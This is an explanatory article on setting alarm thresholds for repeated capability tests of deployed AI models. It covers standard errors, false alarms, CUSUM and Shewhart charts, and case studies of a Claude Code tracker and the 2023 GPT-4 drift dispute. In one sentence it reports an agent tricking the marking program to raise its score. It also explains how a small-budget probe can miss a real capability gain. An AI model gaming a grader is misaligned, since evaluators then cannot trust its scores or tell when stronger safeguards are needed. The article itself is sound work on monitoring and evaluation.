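# Setting alarm thresholds for repeated capability tests of deployed AI models

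## Repeated capability tests and the two kinds of alarm error

A capability probe is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators repeatedly give an AI model to measure what it can do. The tasks might be repairing faults in real software or breaking into practice computer networks, and a program usually marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Developers and government testing bodies run such tests before a release. They also have reason to repeat them afterwards, because a model can become more capable once it is in use and may then need stronger safeguards.

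When a capability test is repeated, the score varies slightly each time even if the model has not changed, so someone has to decide in advance how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Setting this threshold too low causes frequent false alarms, while setting it too high means that a real gain in ability goes unnoticed.

### What can change after release

A deployed model can keep its name while much of the system behind it changes. Huang (2026) points out in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that a score for an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) belongs to a whole configuration. The configuration includes the model, its prompts, its budget and its harness (the software around the model, also called a scaffold). Changing any of these can change the score.

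The most obvious change is to the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, two successive versions of its Mythos Preview model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to solve both of the institute's simulated attack networks from start to finish.

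The harness and the prompt can change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, gives an example of each. A bug in the coding tool's harness deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once, which made the model forgetful. Three weeks later, the company added a line to the tool's system prompt that limited the length of answers. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line.

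A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write while working on a task. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budgets to between ten and a thousand times the defaults, the same models scored substantially higher on several benchmarks. The last factor is the software and hardware on which the model and its tasks run. When engineers at Anthropic set up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, as many as 6% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors.

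Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds to this list the document collections that a model searches, the feedback it gets from users and the rules that govern its refusals. Xie proposes treating a deployed model much like a factory production line, as a process that needs ongoing measurement.

### How far a score moves by chance

The pass rate is the share of tasks the model solves in one round of a probe. The baseline is the pass rate that evaluators compare later rounds against. Some of the gap between the two will be due to chance. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured pass rate and the true one. For a true pass rate p and n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), by the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024).

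If a probe has 50 tasks and the model's true pass rate is 50%, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. The score will fall below 43% or above 57% in roughly a third of rounds, even if the model has not changed.

Now suppose that the evaluators raise an alarm whenever the model solves at least 32 of the 50 tasks, which is 64%. An unchanged model will still get there in 3.2% of rounds. Each of those alarms is a false alarm, meaning an alarm when capability has not changed. (The customary target is 5%, but tasks come in whole numbers, and an alarm at 31 tasks would give 5.9%.)

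The opposite error is a miss, a real change that raises no alarm. If the model's true pass rate rises to 60%, it will pass at least 32 tasks in only 34% of rounds, so the test will miss the change in the other 66%. The 34% is the test's power, the probability of detecting a change of a given size. The pass rate would have to rise by about 18 points to trigger the alarm in four rounds out of five.

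Adding tasks lets a test detect smaller differences, but the improvement is slow. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, is n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ², where n is the number of questions, δ is the difference to detect, and V is the variance of the question-by-question differences. With V at 1/9, which he considers reasonable, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many questions, because δ is squared.

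The 7 points in the example are a worst case, though, for a probe that reuses its tasks. *New Report*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between how a model does on exactly these tasks and how it would do on all tasks of the same sort. The simple formula fits the second question. For the first, it overstates the noise, because the same tasks come back every round and the luck of choosing them doesn't affect the comparison. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 25 of the tasks and never solves the other 25 scores 50% every time, with no noise. If the model's chance of solving each task is instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as in one of Miller's examples, a third of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, and the noise from round to round on 50 tasks is 5.8 points.

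Measurements on real agents support this. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 software repairs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. One combination averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, where the simple formula would predict 2.1. Even so, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Half of the runs used temperature 0, at which a model should always choose the most likely next word and so repeat itself exactly. The models did not, partly because the software that runs them rounds numbers and groups requests differently from one run to the next.

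Two runs of a probe are enough to estimate this noise, by counting the tasks whose result flips. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between two runs at temperature 0. If the runs are independent, the average variance per task is half the flip rate, so the score on a probe of 50 tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.0577/50), or about 3.4 points.

The same tasks tend to flip between passing and failing. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of one configuration on 32 test points, of which 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 had mixed results. Repeating every task is better than dropping the unstable ones, because borderline tasks are also where a small gain in ability is likely to show first. Four attempts per task halve the noise between rounds but quadruple the cost. For SWE-bench Verified, *Identical Runs, Different Results*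 (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 full runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

A difference of a few points on a public leaderboard can mean little. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with at least five tries per task, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbouring agents are statistically indistinguishable. The agents ranked 5th to 13th score between 67% and 62%, and the simple standard error for 89 tasks at these pass rates is about 5 points, as wide as that whole group. Extra tries do not help much because an agent tends to pass or fail the same tasks each time. An analyst who counts every try as independent gets margins of error half as wide as they should be. Agents further apart in the ranking are easier to tell apart, and only 23% of all 325 possible pairs are indistinguishable.

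Newer analyses agree that the top-ranked entries are hard to separate. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found no significant difference in any of the 45 pairs within the top ten, on either Terminal-Bench 2.0 or SWE-bench Verified. Their test has 80% power to detect a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between adjacent SWE-bench entries was 1.4 points. Huang used a different method and also separated none of the 45 SWE-bench pairs. On the current version, Terminal-Bench 3.0, the two leading entries score 34.4% and 33.8% on 74 tasks, a difference of less than half a task.

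A leaderboard compares different agents, usually to judge how they would do on tasks in general, whereas a repeated probe compares one model's scores with its own earlier scores on the same tasks. The noise in a probe should therefore be smaller than these results suggest, but a rise of 2 or 3 points in a single round of 50 or 90 tasks is still weak evidence that the model has become more capable.

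### Why a one-off test fails when repeated

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time a team runs it on an unchanged model. If the rounds are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in k rounds is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% after 10 rounds and 79% after 30. A team that runs the test every day will therefore probably investigate an unchanged model within a month.

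The formula assumes that rounds are independent, but comparisons with a shared baseline are not. Suppose the evaluators measure the baseline in a single round of 50 tasks and compare all 30 later rounds with it. If the baseline round came out low by chance, every later round will look high. The chance of at least one false alarm falls to roughly 40%, but the expected number stays at 1.5, so false alarms come in clusters. These clusters look like a real, lasting rise. Averaging ten rounds gives a much safer baseline, with a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 7 for a single round.

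A stricter test limits the overall chance of a false alarm only over a fixed number of rounds. A false-alarm rate of 0.17% per round would hold that chance to 5% over 30 rounds, but monitoring doesn't stop after 30 rounds. At any constant rate above zero, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as the rounds continue, and "significant at 5%" no longer usefully describes the procedure.

For repeated tests, average run length is a better measure than significance level, and detection delay is a better measure than power. The average run length is the average number of rounds until an alarm, and it should be long while nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines the average run length as the expected time of the alarm if the change never comes. One of its measures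 of delay is the expected wait for an alarm when the change occurs at the least favourable moment.

Both average run lengths are easy to calculate for a rule applied to each round separately. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (statistical process control, the factory discipline these ideas come from) gives the average run length as 1 divided by the false-alarm rate when nothing has changed, and as 1 divided by the power after a change. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore takes 20 rounds on average to raise its first false alarm, though in about half of cases the alarm comes by round 14.

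The table applies these formulas to the 50-task probe, assuming a known baseline of 50% and the same chance of success on every task. A single round raises an alarm if its score exceeds the control limit, which here lies just below the number of tasks in the first column. Waiting times count the first round after the change as round one.

| Alarm at | False alarms per round | Average run length with no change | Average wait after a rise to 60% | Average wait after a rise to 70% |
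|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tasks (64%) | 3.2% | 31 rounds | 3 rounds | 1.2 rounds |
| 36 tasks (72%) | 0.13% | about 770 rounds | 18.5 rounds | 2.2 rounds |

Raising the limit by four tasks makes false alarms 25 times rarer. It delays detection of a large jump in ability by about one round, but makes the wait for a 10-point rise six times as long. Xie and colleagues show the same tradeoff in a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With the alarm level at 2, CUSUM, a method that adds up evidence over many rounds, detected the rise 60 observations after it occurred. A level of 1 would have caught it much sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

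Methods that pool evidence across rounds improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. Others correct for running many tests at once or, like e-processes, keep their limit on false alarms no matter how often someone checks the results. None of these methods eliminates both kinds of error.

### Watching for falls and watching for rises

Most monitoring of deployed models is meant to detect falls in quality, so that a company knows whether an update has made its product worse. Safety monitoring is meant to detect rises in capability, because a model that has gained a dangerous ability may need stronger safeguards. The mathematics is the same in both directions, so an alarm at 18 tasks or fewer has the same false-alarm rate as an alarm at 32 or more, but the consequences of an error are different.

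For a quality team, a false alarm wastes some engineering time and may lead the team to withdraw a good update, while a miss leaves users with a worse product until someone notices. For example, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code on March 4, 2026 and restored it on April 7. In early March, the company had trouble distinguishing complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Five weeks of weaker answers is annoying for users and bad for business, but the company could reverse the change.

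A false alarm leads to a fuller set of tests, and possibly some days of unnecessary restrictions on the model. A miss can leave a dangerous ability in public use behind safeguards meant for a weaker model, and the harm may not be reversible. This favors a lower limit, at least where the follow-up test takes few resources. With weekly rounds, the limit of 32 tasks in the table produces a false alarm about every seven months and detects a 10-point rise after three rounds on average. The limit of 36 produces a false alarm about once in 15 years but takes four months on average to detect the same rise. A safety team seems to have little reason to prefer the limit of 36 unless each alarm triggers a response that takes a great deal of resources.

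Technical faults also affect quality monitoring and safety monitoring differently. Crashed machines, time limits and small budgets nearly always lower scores. In quality monitoring, the lower scores cause alarms, which at least lead someone to look for the fault. In safety monitoring, they can hide a real rise in capability and prevent an alarm. Scores can also rise without a real gain in capability, as when an agent tricks the marking program, which Dong and colleagues found in two runs of one model. But evaluators can check for this when they investigate the alarm.

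A harder problem arises when a model's capability rises but its test score does not. Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can on a test, and a probe with a small token budget does little of this. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually pull ahead of older ones at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and do so more reliably. Repeated probes at a small budget can therefore show the same pass rate while the capability that matters for safety grows, and no alarm threshold will detect that growth. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure performance over a wide range of budgets and compare models at matched budgets.

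## A daily coding test of Claude Code

MarginLab, a company with no ties to the large AI developers, runs a public test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every day its tracker gives the agent about 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The tasks are fairly large, with reference solutions that change 107 lines across four files on average. The tracker reports daily, weekly and monthly pass rates, and it raises an alarm when any of them differs from the baseline at the 5% significance level.

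The company built the tracker to detect drops in performance, after Anthropic explained in September 2025 how faults had degraded Claude's answers. The tracker runs the tasks in the same client that customers use. In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, qwesr123 quotes the company's description: "We always use the latest available Claude Code release". The company also always uses the top model. The score therefore reflects what a customer gets that day, but the pass rate alone doesn't show whether a change came from the model or the client.

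With 50 tasks and a pass rate near 58%, the standard error of a daily score is 7 percentage points. MarginLab's developer conceded that the daily confidence intervals were too wide to be very useful and said the weekly totals were more sensitive. He wanted more tasks but found them expensive. At Anthropic's list prices, 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day, so MarginLab ran them on a $200-a-month subscription instead.

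The alarm thresholds shrink as runs accumulate. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives them as 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. If the true pass rate fell from 58% to 54%, the daily alarm would go off on about 11% of days, compared with 6% if nothing had changed. Only the totals over longer periods might reveal a change that small.

### The alarm of January 2026

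In late January 2026, the tracker reported a significant fall in Claude Code's pass rate with the model Opus 4.5. The rate was 54% over 655 runs, about 13 days' worth, compared with a baseline of 58%.

Statisticians usually divide such a gap by its standard error to get z. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the baseline of 58% is exact, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.93 points, and z is 4/1.93 = 2.1. An unchanged agent would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

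But MarginLab's baseline was also measured, so it has its own uncertainty. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the alarm, which the site frontpage reproduces, objected that the tracker seemed to count the uncertainty on only one side of the comparison. If the baseline had come from another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times larger, about 2.7 points. The z-score would then be 1.5, a gap that chance produces about one time in seven, and there would be no alarm. Rounding does not change this, because even a gap of 5 points would give a z-score of only 1.8.

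For z to stay above 1.96, the baseline would have needed more than 5,000 runs, or over three months of testing at 50 runs a day, but Opus 4.5 had been on the market for about two months. The commenter appears to have been right, since the published threshold of 2.3 points for 1,400 runs is lower than the 2.6 points that the simple formula gives even with a perfect baseline.

Another commenter pointed out that the chart began on January 8, well after the model's release, and wondered whether that day's score was unusually high. Testing may simply have begun then. Still, testers have to fix the baseline before they see the later scores, because choosing a start date afterwards can make ordinary noise look like a decline.

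An engineer on the Claude Code team replied in the same discussion that a fault had entered the harness on January 26 and that the team had removed it on January 28. The fault may account for part of the fall that set off the alarm, but probably not all of it. A fall of 4 points over 655 runs amounts to 26 fewer solved tasks. Three days of testing are 150 runs, so the fault would have had to lower the pass rate by about 17 points on each of those days to explain the whole fall. That is more than the daily threshold of about 14 points, so it would probably have set off the daily alarm as well.

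The tracker can also miss a real fault. On April 6, 2026, amid complaints that the agent had become careless, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker was "reporting Nominal". Anthropic later confirmed three faults in the harness. One affected only sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. An automated benchmark run presumably never sits idle that long, so no threshold would have let the tracker detect that fault.

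### Whether the same tasks recur each day

All of these values of z are based on the assumption that the 655 runs are independent draws. That is roughly right if MarginLab picks new tasks each day, but it overstates the noise in the comparison if MarginLab repeats the same 50, because tasks the agent always or never solves add none.

MarginLab says it uses a curated subset of SWE-Bench Pro but does not say how large the subset is. A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark wrote on frontpage that "it seems like" the company runs one subset of 50 tasks once a day. This is probably right, but it is an outsider's inference.

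The answer matters a lot for the January alarm. LiveNerf is a useful comparison because it does repeat its tasks. Every day it asks Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions through a fixed version of Claude Code (NinjaHawk, 2026, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*). The first ten days gave a baseline score of 58.4%. The score was 0.7 points above the baseline over the next ten days and 1.5 points below it over the ten after that, and each difference had a standard error of 1.8 points. If each question ran once a day and all runs were independent, the standard error would be 2.5 points, so repeating the questions removed about half of the variance.

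Halving the variance of the January figures raises z from 1.5 to 2.0, just past the threshold, even with a baseline as noisy as the later sample. The gain could be larger, because NinjaHawk deliberately chose unstable questions. In a screening of 2,336 questions, with four attempts at each, Opus 5.5 gave a mix of right and wrong answers on about 3%, and the panel came from those. With the 11.5% flip rate of the *WatchPoint* study, z would be 3.0, and the alarm would look reliable.

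So the published numbers are compatible with a z from 1.5 to 3, depending on a detail that MarginLab could settle by publishing results for each task.

Thirteen runs of the same 50 tasks measure performance on those tasks precisely but are weak evidence about coding ability in general. The tasks must also stay the same. If a third of the variance comes from differences between tasks, replacing them with another 50 of the same kind can shift the average score by nearly 6 points by chance, and more runs of the new tasks won't correct the shift.

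Some noise also affects all of a day's runs together, for example if Anthropic's servers are overloaded at the hour of the test. Repeating tasks doesn't reduce this noise, and the binomial formula ignores it. If such shared disturbances moved each day's score by 3 points, the January z would drop from 2.1 to 1.9 even with an exact baseline. Estimating the noise from the spread of the daily scores would account for them. The SWE-bench co-author suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would also average out some of the variation within a day. At MarginLab's prices, that would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day.

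Some of the test's tasks may also be broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are. Some have tests so loose that incomplete fixes pass, and others have prompts that point the model towards the wrong behaviour. MarginLab's curation may have removed many of these. If 15 of its 50 tasks were impossible to pass, a gain of 10 points on the other 35 would be only 7 points overall. Tasks with unstable results deserve extra suspicion, because the instability may come from the grading. Among 80 questions that NinjaHawk audited, eight had answer keys that looked wrong and around 30 were ambiguous. NinjaHawk documented the problems but left the panel unchanged, which seems the right choice once a baseline exists.

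NinjaHawk also tested whether the probe could detect known changes, a check any monitoring team could copy. Lowering the model's reasoning effort from high to low cut accuracy by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, and cut output length by 62%. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 changed accuracy by 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3, and cut output length by 23%. The accuracy scores therefore did not reliably distinguish the two models. MarginLab records tokens, running time and tool calls as well as the pass rate. These measures are easy to collect, and a jump in any of them is a reason to run a fuller test, although it does not prove that the model's ability has changed.

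### A Shewhart chart and a CUSUM on the same scores

MarginLab's daily rule is a control chart with unusually narrow limits. Walter Shewhart set out the method in a 1931 book on manufacturing. He compared each new measurement with limits above and below the usual average, typically three standard deviations ("3 sigma") away. If scores are normally distributed, an unchanged process crosses a limit in 0.27% of rounds, so the average run length is about 370 rounds.

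For 50 tasks and a baseline of 58%, the limits fall at 37% and 79%, so the chart raises an alarm when the model passes 18 or fewer tasks, or 40 or more. False alarms then occur about once in 440 days (the figure differs from 370 because tasks come in whole numbers), while MarginLab's narrower daily limits produce one about every 16 days. The wider limits also make detection slower, and a fall to 54% takes about four months to detect on average. A Shewhart chart judges each day alone, so mildly bad days do not add up to an alarm.

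The CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, remembers. It keeps a running sum of evidence for a change, and its Bernoulli version is made for results that are either a pass or a fail. The user first chooses two pass rates, the baseline p₀ and the rate p₁ that the chart should be quick to detect. After each task, the sum S changes as follows:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + W)

For a rise in the pass rate, W is ln(p₁/p₀) after a pass and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) after a fail, where ln is the natural logarithm. The first value is positive and the second negative, so passes raise the sum S and fails lower it. While the pass rate is unchanged, S falls on average, but it can't go below zero. This prevents a long period without change from building up a negative total that would delay the alarm after a later rise. The alarm is triggered when S reaches a set threshold. To detect falls, the user runs a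 second sum with p₁ below p₀.

For the earlier 50-task probe with a baseline of 50%, tuned to detect a rise to 60%, each pass adds 0.182 to the running total and each fail subtracts 0.223. A round with X passes therefore changes the total by 0.405 × (X − 27.5). Dividing by 0.405 gives a rule that is easy to apply by hand. After each round, the tester adds the number of tasks solved, subtracts 27.5, and replaces any negative total with zero. An alarm threshold of 13 on this scale gives slightly fewer false alarms than a control limit of 36 tasks, the upper 3-sigma limit for this probe.

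We can compare the two methods on an invented series. In the first ten rounds, the true pass rate is 50%, and the model solves 24, 30, 21, 27, 25, 19, 28, 26, 23 and 27 tasks. Neither method raises an alarm. The CUSUM reaches 2.5 after the second round and is back at zero by the tenth. From round 11, the true rate is 60%.

| Round | Tasks solved | Shewhart chart (alarm at 36) | CUSUM (alarm at 13) |
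|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 31 | no alarm | 3.5 |
| 12 | 27 | no alarm | 3.0 |
| 13 | 33 | no alarm | 8.5 |
| 14 | 29 | no alarm | 10.0 |
| 15 | 26 | no alarm | 8.5 |
| 16 | 34 | no alarm | 15.0, alarm |

The CUSUM detects the rise in its sixth round, though no single score in the table is unusual. A control limit of 32 tasks would have detected it earlier, in round 13, but would raise a false alarm every 31 rounds on average.

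One series is weak evidence, so the next table gives the average number of rounds until an alarm. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation, with the sum starting at zero.

| True pass rate | Shewhart chart (alarm at 36) | CUSUM (alarm at 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, no change | about 770 | about 850 |
| 55% | 96 | 23 |
| 60% | 18.5 | 6 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The Shewhart chart and the CUSUM perform almost equally well on the 20-point jump, and the Shewhart chart is easier to explain. The CUSUM detects smaller, lasting rises three or four times faster, without more false alarms. The Shewhart chart is better at detecting a rise that disappears after one round, so many users of control charts run both.

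The CUSUM would help MarginLab too, but 50 tasks a day would still be too few. The lower 3-sigma limit gives a false alarm about every two years and takes four months to detect a fall from 58% to 54%. A CUSUM tuned to that fall, with the same rate of false alarms, needs a little over three weeks. The January alarm came after about 13 days of data, which is faster than the average for a well-tuned CUSUM, but only because the tracker allows far more false alarms. The tracker also tests three totals every day, each with a 5% chance of error, and does not correct for the number of tests. Consecutive monthly totals share nearly all their runs, so one unlucky week can make a false alarm last for much of the month.

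At least one public tracker already uses a method closely related to the CUSUM. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes daily results for coding, reasoning and tool use, each with its own Page-Hinkley detector, which adds up deviations from the average so far. On November 13, 2026, with 50 to 52 days of history, none of the three detectors had found a sustained decline in that model. They are designed to find declines, so detecting a rise would require a second set.

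### Fixed and moving baselines

A CUSUM's greater speed also makes it more sensitive to errors in its baseline. Suppose the evaluators measure 50% when the true pass rate is 52%, an ordinary error for a baseline of ten rounds. Every round then adds a little false evidence of a rise, although the model has not changed. The Shewhart chart's average run length drops from 770 rounds to about 320, and the CUSUM's drops from 850 to about 150. If the baseline is too high instead, false alarms become rarer but real rises take longer to detect. A team that adopts a CUSUM should therefore run more baseline rounds than a team that only checks for large jumps, or use a greater height until the baseline has settled.

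A tracker has nothing to compare new results with until it has collected a baseline. When Anthropic releases a new top model, MarginLab switches to it and suspends alarms until the tracker has measured the new pass rate. AI Stupid Level activates its detectors after ten days of results and has to start again when the tests change. NinjaHawk began testing two and a half days after the release of Opus 5.5 and used the first ten days of testing as the baseline, so it would miss a fault or improvement in the first two days after the release.

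A change during the learning period distorts the baseline for all later comparisons. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% halfway through, the baseline comes out near 55%, and the model then appears to have gained only 5 points. The CUSUM's expected delay in detecting the change grows from about 6 rounds to more than 20. Changes are most likely in the first weeks after a release, as engineers correct early faults and users discover what the new model can do.

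A fresh baseline for each model makes sense for a quality tracker, because customers want to know whether the model they chose is still as good as it was. A safety team also needs to see the jump from one model to the next, which may be the largest gain in capability all year, and resetting the baseline would remove it from the chart. The team can shorten the blind period by running the probe on the new model before release. If the old model is still available, the team can also run both on the same tasks for a while to measure the jump and check whether the harness or the servers changed at the same time.

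Another approach is to use a moving baseline, which recalculates the limits after every round from the last w rounds, say the last 20. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested fixed and moving baselines on a simulated group of five AI agents that asked one another questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The chart tracked a summary of how the group's answers shifted. With limits fixed from an early stretch of the simulation, it repeatedly raised false alarms when the agents were only adapting to the changes. With limits from the most recent 200 steps, the false alarms mostly stopped.

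The same paper proves that once a lasting shift has filled the whole baseline window, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. On the 50-task probe with a window of 20 rounds, a lasting rise from 50% to 60% lifts the baseline by half a point each round until it also reaches 60%. The Shewhart chart would catch the rise before then only about three times in ten.

Slow gains are harder to detect. A pass rate that climbs a quarter of a point every week rises 13 points in a year, but a baseline averaged over the last 20 weeks trails it by only 2.6 points, well within the noise of a single round. Changing to a CUSUM doesn't solve this. Helm and colleagues show that a CUSUM measured against a moving baseline keeps only the evidence it gathered while the shift was entering the window. In the example, the rule subtracts 27.5 tasks when 25 are expected. This discounts the first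 5 points of any rise, so a lag of 2.6 points does not reliably accumulate.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every slow harmful drift. Their simulation treats learning as harmless, so the chart should ignore it. But evaluators running a capability probe need to know if a deployed model has become better at, say, breaking into computer networks, whatever the reason. Safety monitoring therefore has little reason to use a moving baseline, except in a second chart for sudden events. AI Stupid Level does something similar. Its hourly check compares results on two fixed test prompts with those from the previous week to catch a collapse, while its daily detectors use a longer history.

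The weakness of a fixed baseline is that the test itself can change. A software library that the tasks depend on may disappear, or the grading program may be updated. The evaluators should then measure a new baseline, write down the reason, and carry over any gain the old chart had already recorded.

### Tasks of different difficulty

The Bernoulli CUSUM above gives every pass the same weight, which works only when every round contains the same tasks. The mix can change even in a frozen panel if some tasks crash. MarginLab's total of 655 runs is not a multiple of 50, so a few tasks presumably dropped out on some days.

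Suppose a model solves 70% of a probe's easy tasks and 20% of its hard ones. It should pass 25 tasks in a round with 30 easy and 20 hard tasks, and 30 in a round with 40 easy and 10 hard. A plain CUSUM would register the second round as a 10-point gain in ability, although only the mix of tasks changed.

Surgeons had this problem first. A hospital that monitors deaths after heart operations can't treat a frail patient of 80 and a healthy one of 50 alike, or it will raise alarms about whichever surgeon accepts the hardest cases. Stefan Steiner and colleagues proposed a risk-adjusted CUSUM in 2000, in which each result is weighed against the risk that the patient carried into the operation. For a capability probe, the equivalent of the patient's risk is the chance p that the unchanged model solves a particular task. The chart then looks for a rise in the odds of success, by a factor R, on every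 task at once. A pass and a fail change the sum by

W(pass) = ln(R/(1 − p + Rp)) and W(fail) = ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)).

With R = 1.5, a task that starts at 50% rises to 60%, as in the earlier example. The weights for three tasks are:

| Chance of success at baseline | Change after a pass | Change after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.357 | −0.049 |
| 50% | +0.182 | −0.223 |
| 90% | +0.034 | −0.372 |

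Solving a hard task counts about ten times as much as solving an easy one, and failing an easy task counts heavily against a rise. Because each task has its own expectation, evaluators can drop a broken task or rotate tasks between rounds without creating a false gain. Rotation also helps because a panel that never changes may leak into a model's training data.

The method requires a good estimate of p for every task, which takes many baseline attempts. With ten attempts, the standard error of a task's estimated pass rate can be as high as 16 percentage points. Errors in either direction partly cancel across 50 tasks, but a newly added task with only one or two attempts has hardly any baseline. Evaluators could instead group tasks into a few bands of difficulty and estimate one pass rate for each band.

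A more serious limitation for safety purposes is the assumption that the odds rise by the same factor on every task. A new ability may let the model solve a few tasks it has never solved before without improving its results on the others. With R = 1.5, a first success on such a task adds at most 0.405 to the sum. The height of 13 in the earlier example equals about 5.3 on this scale, so it would take 13 of these successes to raise an alarm if the other results were neutral.

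An evaluator may want a separate rule for rerunning a task several times whenever the model solves it after failing it in every baseline round. The success will often be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 5% on a task has a 60% chance of failing it ten times in a row. But a few repeats take little extra work, and a task that went from never to usually solved deserves attention even if the overall pass rate has barely moved.

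## A false alarm about GPT-4 and missed changes in Claude

In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a paper from Stanford and Berkeley, seemed to confirm it. OpenAI still offered the March and June versions of its models, so the researchers could put the same questions to both.

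In one test, the model had to decide whether each of 500 numbers was prime and was told to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

The fall in accuracy on the prime numbers is nearly 100 standard errors, so chance can't explain it, and it would have crossed any control limit. The problem was in the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes.

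Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, with no factor below 30 that would make the answer easy to spot. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the other direction. The models mostly didn't do the arithmetic. In one answer, GPT-4 correctly listed the possible divisors, then said none divided the number without trying any. On a test made only of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%. On an even mix of primes and composites, both score 50%.

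The programming result had a similar cause. The June version put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and the marking program rejected the marks. In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed them and graded the code again. GPT-4 then solved 52% of the problems in March and 70% in June. The first measure had therefore shown a 42-point fall where the code itself had improved by 18 points. (That is nine problems out of 50, which falls just short of significance in an ordinary comparison, with a z of 1.9.)

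The authors also added composite numbers to the prime test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. The March version did better than guessing on this mixed set, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had found all the models equally bad. The results may differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out the easy composites. Part of the remaining fall seems to come from the June version not following the instruction to reason step by step. In the original test, GPT-4's average answer had shrunk from 821 characters to 4.

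### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. They say that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is expensive, and that later fine-tuning mostly changes its behaviour. In an October 2023 talk, they added that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability out of the newer model.

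They therefore expected capabilities to stay largely the same between updates. A safety team shouldn't rely on that today, when two successive versions of Mythos Preview can differ in whether they break into a simulated network. But the distinction still matters for interpreting an alarm, because errors like those of 2023 can also make a model look more capable. GPT-3.5 gained 79 points on the prime number questions, mostly by changing its usual guess. An agent built on GPT-4 went from 1.2% to 37.8% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia. In at least some cases, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a form that the agent's software couldn't read.

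Whether the HotpotQA result would count as a false alarm depends on what the probe is meant to measure. Customers who used that software did get a much better agent in June. But someone who had rewritten the software to accept the March version's answers could probably have had much of the improvement three months earlier. That possibility matters more for a capability threshold, because a determined attacker will do the rewriting.

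Three checks would have exposed most of these problems: a probe whose correct answers are evenly split, a marking program that tolerates differences in format, and a second prompt for any task whose result has changed. All of them take less work than a full investigation. Running the same version twice also helps. When Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 on a survey of opinions, 2.8% of the answers differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed, so the change was larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

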